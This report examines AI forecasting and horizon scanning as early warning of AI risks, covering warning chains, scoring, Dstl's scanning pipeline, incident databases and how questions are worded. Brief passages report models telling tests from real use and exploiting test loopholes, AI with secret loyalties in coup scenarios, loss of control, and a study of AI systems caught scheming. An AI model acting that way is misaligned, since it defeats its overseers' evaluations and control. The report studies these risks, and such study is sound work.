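# AI forecasting systems as early warning of AI risks

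## What an early warning of AI risk has to do

An early warning system lets people notice a danger, judge how likely it is and act before it arrives. Governments run such systems for floods, cyclones and epidemics. Some researchers who worry about artificial intelligence want one for the dangers from AI itself, and they would give much of the forecasting to AI. They would use language-model forecasters, which are programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user types a question about the future, and the program searches news and other data and gives a probability, usually with reasons. On ordinary world events, the best of these programs now do about as well as the best human forecasters.

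An accurate probability is only part of a warning. Someone also has to know enough to ask the right question, and someone has to act on the answer. With AI, the people who know enough to ask are often not the people who need the warning.

### Three dangers, and who sees them first

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions. This can happen because developers train a model on a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want. The most extreme outcome is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but that judgement was based on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover models released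 in 2026.

Most of the early evidence that a model is misaligned is inside the company that built it. Developers know which data they trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. They also run models in-house that are more capable than anything the public can use. Even developers can miss signs of misalignment, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

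People may also misuse an AI system that works as designed, for fraud, blackmail, hacking or, in the worst case, help with a biological weapon. Evidence of this misuse is scattered. The AI company can see suspicious requests to its own service, the hospital or bank sees the attack, and the police receive the complaint. Misuse of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, is even harder to trace because the user can run it where the developer can't see what they do.

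Misuse leaves more public traces than the other dangers do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud is strong and that the number of incidents is growing fast. Forecasters can also start from the FBI's figures for losses from cyber-enabled crime, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes, although these figures don't separate crime that used AI from crime that didn't. Biological misuse is the exception, because developers hold the evidence. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

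Finally, a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, says the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are not immune. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, describes how a plot might not need them. In its scenario, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the firm's next system and gradually turn it to their own ends. Forethought adds the possibility of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Because the plotters hold the early evidence and have strong reason to hide it, anyone else would depend on oversight inside the company, ministry or army, if there is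 any, to learn of the plot.

### The warning chain

Disaster planners have long treated a warning as a series of dependent steps. *Early warning system* (2017), a definition from the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. If any of them fails, the whole system can fail. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) likewise counts a warning system as effective only when people act on it.

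It helps to divide the warning chain for AI risk into five links, shown here with an invented case. A security firm notices that criminals are using a freely downloadable AI model to probe the control software of water utilities. An analyst turns this sign into a question with a definite answer, such as whether such an attack will cut off water to at least 100,000 people within six months. A forecaster, human or machine, gives a probability and revises it as news comes in. When the probability passes an agreed level, an official raises an alarm. The utilities then act by patching the software or switching to manual control.

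Each step can fail on its own. The security firm may withhold its finding for commercial reasons. The analyst may ask the wrong question, such as one about electricity. The forecaster may say 2 per cent when 20 would be right, or may say 20 to an agency that never decided whether 20 per cent is high enough to act on. Finally, the warning may be accurate and still change nothing. Governments have failed to act on accurate warnings often enough that researchers speak of a warning-response gap.

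Accurate forecasts alone do not make early warning reliable. Suppose each of the five links in the chain works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). With a perfect forecaster, that rises to only about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). These numbers are made up, and real links probably fail together (an agency that ignores alarms is unlikely to have asked good questions), but the other links still limit how much a better forecaster can help.

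A warning's lead time, the gap between the warning and the event, should also be at least as long as the response time, which is how long a useful action takes. If the utilities need ten days to patch their software, a warning three weeks ahead is plenty, but one two days ahead leaves them only cruder measures. A legislature would need its warning years ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Waiting usually improves the forecast, but it always shortens the lead time. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma": officials may choose ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence.

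One option is to decide in advance what will count as a warning sign. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim recommend that government track a small set of indicators, including how long AI systems can work alone and how much AI speeds up AI research, and tie them to decision points. They also suggest that policymakers ask anyone who proposes waiting whether they expect the evidence to arrive before the policy window closes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests similar triggers, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. If that happened, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to reconsider.

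### Forecasts that someone can score

Officials have often received warnings in words rather than numbers. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the US joint chiefs of staff about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the chances of success at roughly 30 per cent, but told him the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean the odds were better than that, and the invasion failed. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the case to argue for numbers. A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, for how likely an event is by a given date. At a conference described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock observed that phrases such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 per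 cent, which suits experts who don't want to be shown to be wrong.

In the 1980s, Tetlock set out to expose experts' errors in predicting politics and economics. He collected their predictions, compared them with what happened, and found that the experts did barely better than chance. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, later turned the method into a contest. Five research teams competed in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program from 2011 to 2015. Each team recruited volunteers to answer about 100 questions a year on elections, conflicts, epidemics and economies, and sent its forecasts daily to an independent evaluator.

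A forecasting contest needs questions that can be settled. "Resolution" means both the organisers' declaration of the outcome and the written rules they follow in making it. The ACE question "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" left little room for dispute, but AI questions tend to leave more. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. Many people would say this met the question's condition, but it did not under the written rules, because Anthropic had already released the models.

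IARPA scored the teams with the Brier score, which meteorologists first used to check weather forecasts. With f for the stated probability, o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not) and N for the number of questions, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25. (Some studies add the squared gaps for the event and for its opposite, which doubles every score, so figures from different studies need care.)

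Squaring the error encourages forecasters to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the true probability is p and states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p, and the second comes from the uncertainty of the event, which nobody can remove. For rare disasters, however, the score is a weak test. Suppose one of a hundred dangers comes true. A forecaster who gave each a 1 per cent chance averages 0.0099. One who gave each no chance averages 0.01, which is barely worse, despite having ruled out the disaster that happened.

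The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin. It improved on the benchmark, a plain average of forecasters, by about 70 per cent, according to the US government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. Part of the gain came from an hour of online training, which made individuals about 10 per cent more accurate. Another part came from a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and moved some of the combined forecasts closer to 0 or 1. Much of it came from identifying the best forecasters. The team named the top 2 per cent of each year's participants superforecasters, and they stayed accurate in later years, which luck would not explain. Their Brier scores averaged 0.093, against 0.136 for trained teams and 0.189 for untrained individuals.

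Such a score depends on two separate skills. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster puts at 10 per cent should happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Tetlock calls this "resolution", a word forecasters also use for settling a question. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and nobody could base an alarm on the forecast. According to a September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters discriminated between events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, which amounts to 240 days of extra lead time for a warning system.

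Good forecasters usually start from a base rate (how often events of a given kind have happened in the past) and then adjust for what is special about the case. Between 1970 and 2007, for instance, an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million. Nobody has such a figure for an AI-assisted coup. A forecaster could start from the rate of all coups or of coups in rich democracies only, and the two rates would differ enormously.

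Prediction markets are another way to get a probability from a crowd. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30 per cent. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best-known examples. In ACE, surveys combined with good algorithms did better than markets, but markets don't require anyone to recruit a panel.

### The case for AI forecasters, and the doubts

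In the human tournaments, four of the five ACE teams struggled to find and keep enough volunteers, though the work took each volunteer only about an hour a week. A language-model forecaster answers in minutes for a few dollars. Proponents' main argument is that an agency could therefore, in principle, keep thousands of questions open and update the forecasts every morning. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that cheap predictions could cover questions that human forecasters never get to. *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025), a study by the US policy group SCSP, argues that earlier warning would give decision-makers longer to respond to a crisis. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane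 says the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions as well as answer them.

An AI forecaster that matched the best humans would still be far from perfect. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Harford (2026) points out that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on an index where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfection. He also argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from experts and decision-makers thinking a problem through together, and relying on a machine's number skips that process. His unease about forecasts that depend on the world's most powerful companies is especially relevant here, since some of those companies build the systems that a government would want warnings about. Consulting several models would not bring the safety of several opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that models' errors are highly correlated,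 far more so than those of a mixed group of people.

The hardest objection to early warning is that an AI takeover might give few detectable signs and then move fast. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) raises this possibility and compares such a takeover to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. Six months before the army overthrew President Salvador Allende, his coalition won 44 per cent of the vote, up from 36 per cent in 1970. A forecaster relying on election results would have thought his position was getting stronger.

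## Scanning automatically for signs of new risks

A forecaster can put a probability on a danger only after somebody has thought to ask about it. Horizon scanning, a systematic search of many sources for early signs of new developments, is meant to find dangers that nobody has asked about yet. *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*, from the British civil service's Analysis Function, describes how scanners look for "weak signals", meaning emerging issues that could grow in importance, in academic research, media reports, expert interviews and other organisations' scans. Scanners don't try to predict what will happen. Officials use the findings to write scenarios and check whether current policies would cope with them.

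The work is slow because scanners can't narrow the search much in advance. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, contrast it with a medical review, which starts with a defined topic. Scanners have to look beyond the known topics, so they search as many sources as possible and discard nearly everything they find.

### From 300,000 articles to a shortlist

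Analysts at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used to scan by hand, reading up to 800 articles a month to find new science and technology that mattered to defence. About 1 per cent of the articles were useful. By October 2021 Dstl was asking software firms what automated platforms they could offer (Contracts Finder, 2021). *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a case study from the Analysis Function, describes the pipeline that Dstl's Discovery team has since built.

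The pipeline starts by collecting academic papers and less traditional material from public online sources. A version for AI risk would add news, patents, incident reports and the documents that developers publish about their models. News is hard to collect because many news sites offer no way to download search results. Schmidt and colleagues, who scan for Britain's health research system, wrote a tool that sends a list of queries to Google News, takes up to 100 results for each and merges the duplicates. It then ranks the articles, first by how high Google placed them and then by how many queries found them. Google's undisclosed formula therefore strongly affects what the scanners read first.

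Dstl's software next groups what it has collected by topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts documents by the words that tend to occur together. It has divided millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics. To find new ideas, it stores the papers as a network and picks out those with only weak links to the rest. A paper connected to little else may be the start of something new, or it may simply be poor work. *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the Government Office for Science, describes another approach, in which software flags emerging terminology for human scanners to investigate.

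Both approaches can mistake new language for new danger. A new name for an old technique would look like a discovery. If criminals used AI to break into water utilities, reports of the attacks might use the same words as reports of any other hack, and so be missed. A real development can also change its name as it grows, which makes it hard to track by its words.

After grouping and scoring, Dstl's pipeline filters the articles by age and by more than 200 key phrases, and a large language model assesses the rest against a set of criteria. Language models are good at this kind of sorting. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) gave a model journalists' criteria for a good story, including timeliness, impact and controversy, and compared its choices with experts' labels. The model's F1 score for picking out possible stories was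 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that a model finds most of the right items and flags few wrong ones. But people write the criteria and the key phrases, so the pipeline could miss a danger that none of them had imagined. Controversy would be an especially poor criterion for early warning, because a new danger causes no controversy until people notice it.

Analysts read the articles that remain. There is some support for keeping people at this stage, as past attempts to forecast technology generally did better when they combined data analysis with human judgement, according to *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But analysts' choices can also narrow the search. *Speeding up the process of finding emerging science and technology with AI* describes a platform that the AI company Faculty built for Dstl. The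 platform recommends articles partly based on what analysts looked at before, so it will tend to show them more of what they already find interesting.

### What the hit rate leaves out

The pipeline, which won a government analysis award in 2025, now sorts over 300,000 articles a month. Analysts used to find something to act on in 1 per cent of the articles they read, and now do so in "up to 40 per cent". These are the team's own figures, and "up to" suggests a best result rather than an average. The case study doesn't report how many articles the analysts now read, so the number of useful articles they find each month is unknown.

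The number that matters most for early warning is the share of important signs that the pipeline throws away, and a hit rate doesn't measure it. Suppose 1,000 of the 300,000 articles matter, and the analysts read 500, of which 200 turn out to be useful. Their hit rate is a solid 40 per cent, but they have missed 80 per cent of the articles that matter. These numbers are invented because Dstl has published no real ones. Dstl could estimate the share by having people read a random sample of the rejected articles, but that would be tedious, because in this example they would read about 375 articles on average for each important one they found.

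Schmidt and colleagues came closer to measuring what a tool misses. They tested a second tool on twelve past health scans and four outside datasets. A reviewer marks at least three relevant documents, the tool moves similar ones to the top of the pile, the reviewer marks more, and so on. In theory this cut the reading by about 65 per cent while still finding 95 per cent of the relevant documents. But a reviewer working through new documents can't know when they have found 95 per cent of the relevant ones, and when the researchers added a rule for deciding when to stop, the reduction fell to 20 per cent. The test counted documents as relevant if earlier human reviewers had chosen them, so missing an important sign that those reviewers had also missed would not have lowered the tool's score.

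A better test is whether the signals a system flags turned out to matter later. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to AI research. The team took 25 topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models, and searched the earlier literature for ideas that had been rare at first and then spread. Two researchers checked the candidates and kept 66. Because the names of ideas change, the team counted later papers that cited the early work instead of searching for its original wording. They then asked seven AI systems for at least ten early signals on each topic, telling them to use only evidence from before 2024.

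The best system's top ten answers covered 18.5 per cent of the known signals, and its F1 score was 0.10. The news filter's F1 score was 0.94. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that recognising a good story in a text is far easier than recognising which obscure idea will matter in three years. More searching helped only up to a point. One system covered 6.6 per cent of the signals with no searches and 18.2 per cent with eight rounds, but only 10.4 per cent with no limit on searches.

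Real scanning is probably harder than this test. The systems had information about which topics had succeeded, and some may have learned from their training data what happened after 2023. However, two annotators judged about half of a sample of "wrong" answers plausible, so the systems raised fewer false leads than their scores suggest. The test also covers research ideas rather than dangers, and nobody has run it on a working pipeline such as Dstl's. It is still the closest this field has to a measured miss rate.

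### What practitioners make of it

Many governments now scan for emerging technologies. The OECD's policy guide *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* reviews 129 scanning exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from single government units to international initiatives. *Scan of scans*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, contributed a synthesis of 64 of the openly available ones. The OECD found that the methods vary widely and that some use AI. It highlights advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. It also found that organisations have trouble interpreting early signals and need firmer standards and more international collaboration.

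The OECD also worked with the World Economic Forum on a survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries in mid-2025. Two-thirds already used AI, and 60 per cent of those used it for horizon scanning, according to the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Few had anything like Dstl's pipeline. About half relied on off-the-shelf tools, most commonly Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and only 12 per cent used customised ones. The main benefit they reported was saving time, though only about 10 to 15 per cent for simple uses.

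The survey respondents' most common complaint, at 30 per cent, was that AI output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12 per cent complained that they couldn't see a tool's sources or reasoning, which made its work laborious to check. Some worried that AI systems, because they learn from existing knowledge, struggle with the improbable events and disruptions that people scanning for risks most want to find. The survey measured opinions rather than performance, and its respondents came from the organisers' own networks. But the worry about improbable events fits the BackTrend results, and it would matter a great deal for AI risk, where the worst dangers have no precedent.

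### Scanning for AI's own dangers

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, are a ready-made source for anyone scanning for harm from AI. One of the main ones, the AI Incident Database, takes contributions from the public and relies largely on news coverage. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a 2026 proposal to track AI harm as health agencies track disease.

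Few incidents are likely to reach an incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters they must pass. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definitions. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, only about 6 per cent would enter the database. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States passes easily. Incidents related to terrorism often don't, because governments suppress them for national security reasons. The databases are therefore weak on one of the kinds of misuse where warning is most needed.

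They are also weak outside the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor and the AIAAIC repository, all of which depend mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. They cover slow harms poorly too, because a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, for example, rarely produces an event for anyone to report. Dstl has asked suppliers of scanning software which languages they cover and whether they translate foreign material.

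The databases also cover some companies more closely than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may do more harm than most, or journalists may watch them more closely, and the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

This makes forecasts of incident numbers hard to interpret. Extending a curve fitted to the yearly totals gives a forecast of reports rather than of harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that reports increase when the public pays more attention to AI, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. The public-health proposal tries to correct for such distortions. Its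 model divides incidents by estimates of how much people use a type of system, uses Google search trends to measure public attention, and allows for reports that arrive days or months after the event.

With those corrections, a database could show that a known type of harm was becoming more common and give forecasters a base rate. It would be of little use for the first event of its kind. If criminals used AI to cut off a city's water, the database would include the attack only after it had happened, and only if someone had worked out that AI was involved.

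Social media can reveal new risks sooner than news reports, because users can post about a case within minutes. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched posts on X for cases in which users had caught AI systems scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims the user did not set. But users have to notice and understand the behaviour, and confidentiality rules often prevent developers at companies from sharing what they see. The study concludes that the true rate of scheming is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that only AI developers' internal monitoring could show by how much.

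The British government has begun to pay for more targeted monitoring. Its AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wants to track the dangers of building AI into critical infrastructure such as power and water. In December 2025 the government awarded RAND Europe, a research organisation, a £348,959 contract to develop methods for identifying and monitoring these risks (Contracts Finder, 2026). The work ran from 5 January to 6 July 2026, so a monitor built on those methods could hardly have been running before the middle of 2026. It might then have caught the water-utility case earlier than a news-based database, provided that the utilities or their security firms shared what they saw.

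RAND's *Data Science Lab* uses language models to extract information for horizon scanning, and is building versions that work without an outside connection so that analysts can use them on classified material. That could reduce the dependence on public sources, although RAND does not link the lab to this contract.

The AI Security Institute also tests advanced models itself and publishes reports on trends in what they can do. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has used it to cause harm, so it can give an earlier warning than an incident database. But testers usually find only the abilities they look for.

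## Choosing and wording the questions

A forecaster answers only the question it receives. If an agency asks whether AI-assisted hackers will cut off a city's water this year, and the hackers attack its hospitals instead, the forecast can be accurate but give no warning of the attack. So once scanners find a sign of trouble, someone has to decide exactly what to ask about it.

### From a worry to a question

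A forecast that AI will soon help people design dangerous technology can't be scored, so question writers need a measurable proxy. *Long list of AI questions* suggests asking by what year at least 15 per cent of new US patents will be for designs generated mainly by AI, partly because that would be an early sign of the dangerous ability. This is a loose proxy, because AI could reach 15 per cent by designing household products, and someone designing a weapon is unlikely to apply for a patent.

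The question also needs a deadline, because without one a forecaster who predicted the event can always say that it hasn't happened yet. A near deadline lets the forecast be scored soon, but a warning needs a deadline further away than the time it takes to respond.

Finally, the writer has to name a source that will settle the question, which is often the hardest part. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger who wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed asked an AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its forecast was 7 per cent, with the caveat that a fall of that size would be hard to demonstrate because the US doesn't routinely count colds. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. If an agency had set an alarm at 8 per cent, whether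 her forecast triggered it would have depended on how she read the question.

Some questions never get an answer. Barnett (2023) posted *What credence will the US government assign to existential risk from AI* on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in March 2023, with a deadline at the start of 2025. Twenty-two people gave forecasts, but the platform resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody learned whose forecast was best.

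### Precise or relevant

Writers avoid this by adding rules, but the rules move the question away from the concern behind it. *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, a question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public platform, concerned AI laws passed before 2026. It excluded, among other things, executive orders, new agency rules under existing law, and laws that only fund AI research or define AI. These exclusions prevent arguments over how the question resolves, but an official who wants to know whether Washington is about to regulate AI also cares about executive orders.

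Letting people use judgement when they resolve questions can recover some relevance. RAND's staff kept the right to settle unclear cases by the "spirit" of the question. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) goes further and outlines a "resolution council", a group that would settle questions with no clear source. Question writers could then ask about important things that nobody measures, but forecasters would have to predict how the council will rule as well as what will happen.

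Some surveys ask what a panel of experts will conclude. This gives almost any question a definite answer, but readers can easily mistake a forecast of the panel's conclusion for a forecast of the event itself. A critic found an error caused by this kind of framing in the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its expert panel, and the institute revised the report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

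Prediction markets need the strictest wording because traders make money from any gap between the rules and the ordinary meaning of a question. An AI forecaster has no stake in the outcome, so Astral Codex Ten suggests asking it the intended question, even if nobody could grade the answer afterwards. That seems reasonable for a first look at a new danger, but it is a poor basis for an alarm because nobody can check how accurate the forecaster is on such questions.

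Forecasters can also put all this effort into the wrong question. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former UK Treasury official who now runs a forecasting centre, criticises forecasters for spending weeks debating definitions and far less time finding out what organisations are struggling with. It adds that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at.

### The restriction that did not count

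The clearest recent example of a precise question that failed to measure what mattered concerned governments restricting the initial release of an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute asked it in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of such a restriction in the US, the UK or the EU by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034.

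Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export-control directive at 5.21 pm on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not separate citizens from foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

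A government made a leading AI model unavailable worldwide for 19 days, but this did not count under LEAP's rules because the model had already been released. The rule had a reason, since blocking a release and recalling a product are different powers. Panellists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate the use of AI rather than its release, which is what happened on 12 June. But a minister who had read "50 per cent by 2030" would hardly have felt warned of this.

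Within a fortnight, a harder case for the wording arose when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. This fits LEAP's question much better, except that it was a request, not an order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI complied and announced a public launch for 9 July after government testing and meetings with officials. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch the case to see whether it met the criteria.

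The choice of source could settle that argument by accident. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to summarize news reports. Its entry *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) attributes both companies' limits to government "directives". An automated system that relied on this entry would probably have settled LEAP's question as "yes", while one that relied on Axios would have had to decide whether a request counts as a restriction.

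The panellists who expected an early restriction thought the earliest plausible trigger was a set of powers under the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026. Instead the US used export controls, which it had not previously been known to apply to a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A new version of RAND's question about legislation would have missed this too, since no legislature was involved.

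A warning system could guard against this by asking about the outcome without specifying how it comes about. It could ask, for instance, whether a government order or request will keep the public from using a major developer's newest model for at least seven days before 2030. Both cases would have counted, since the public also had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI began its limited preview on 26 June. However, this wording is easy to find in hindsight, and it would also count delays caused by disputes over privacy or taxes, which have little to do with safety.

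Asking a group of questions is therefore better than searching for one perfect wording. Under the broad question, the agency could ask separately about orders and requests, and about action before and after release. Human panels tire of near-duplicates, but a language-model forecaster could answer twenty for about $160, based on the $8 that Astral Codex Ten reports for the forecast about colds. Someone should also log near misses. LEAP's question was still formally unresolved on 13 June, so an official who looked only at settled questions would have thought that nothing had changed.

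### Questions written by machines

Writing twenty questions about every worry is a lot of work, so several teams have automated it. The simplest method is to fill in a template such as "Will this figure be higher on that date?" ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuously updated test of AI forecasters against superforecasters, generates many of its questions this way from data series. These questions have clear answers and can be resolved automatically. An agency could use templates to track reported losses from cybercrime.

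Question templates can only cover what somebody already measures. The forecasting firm Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in distinguishing these questions from the benchmark's, but early warning of AI risk plainly involves questions with little data.

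Another method is to have a language model draft questions from the news. In an early version, described in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), software collected two months of articles and discarded near-duplicates, because an outdated article could lead to a question with the opposite answer from one based on a newer article. A model then picked out the articles clear and specific enough for a yes-or-no question. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model writes up to three questions per article, which call for a short answer, such as a name, instead of yes or no. Each question comes with a source, a date and an answer format.

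These systems write questions about events that have already happened, which is useful for training and testing forecasters but distorts the sample. Journalists write about dams that burst and rarely about the thousands that hold, so when a model writes a question from an article about a dam, the answer to whether it will burst is usually yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that forecasting from base rates did extremely badly on one such set. The earlier project tried to balance its set by changing details such as the place, but *Pitfalls* calls this an incomplete fix. A forecaster trained on such questions might well learn to expect unusual events and raise too many false alarms.

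Questions about future events avoid this problem. The best measurements of how well machines write them come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company FutureSearch. In autumn 2025 the team gave language-model agents 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, as starting points. The agents searched the web, proposed up to seven rough questions per text and rewrote each with exact rules. Other agents graded the questions for quality, ambiguity and whether software could settle them. The team kept only questions with top marks on all three, then removed duplicates. In January 2026 a group of agents looked up the answers.

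| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions that passed the filters | 1,499 of 14,073 drafts (11 per cent) |
| Questions with no valid answer | 3 of 100 checked by hand; estimated rate 3.9 per cent (range 1.1 to 8.4) |
| Questions the agents settled wrongly | 4 of 100 checked by hand; estimated rate 4.9 per cent (range 1.6 to 9.8) |
| Expert forecasters' ratings of 149 questions | about 75 per cent acceptable, 17 per cent trivial or dull, 8 per cent flawed |
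| Duplicates | none in 180 random pairs |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts because the team allowed for the small sample. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has thrown out about 8 per cent of them over its history, so the machine-written questions look at least as sound. The check for duplicates is weaker than it sounds because the team compared only 15 pairs within each topic, and the largest topic, with 337 questions, contains more than 56,000 possible pairs.

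The type of mistake is more worrying than the number of mistakes. The agents did worst when they had to confirm that something obscure had not happened, because some treated a lack of search results as proof. Everyone would hear about a US attack on Greenland, but few people would notice five new names on a sanctions list. Many signs of AI risk are similarly easy to miss. A system that settled its own questions this way could record "no" for many events that had happened but that nobody had reported.

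The agents also often asked whether a large institution would, within three months, do what it had just announced, and the answer was almost always no. None of the twelve topic groups was about AI, but an agency could cover it by having the agents start from incident reports and developers' safety documents. Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a future focus.

Some start-ups say their systems no longer need a starting text. Toby Shevlane says the most advanced systems can pose their own questions. As an example of where this might be useful, he said his company, Mantic, gives a large American firm likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News. He gave no figures on how many machine-posed questions are worth asking. Users do seem to want help with questions. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* reports that people who build AI forecasting tools,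 some of them in government, keep hearing from users that they would rather have help finding the right questions than another probability.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A catch-all question can cover dangers that nobody has thought of. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would cause, by any route, an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies about a 15 per cent chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), although multiplying medians gives only a rough figure.

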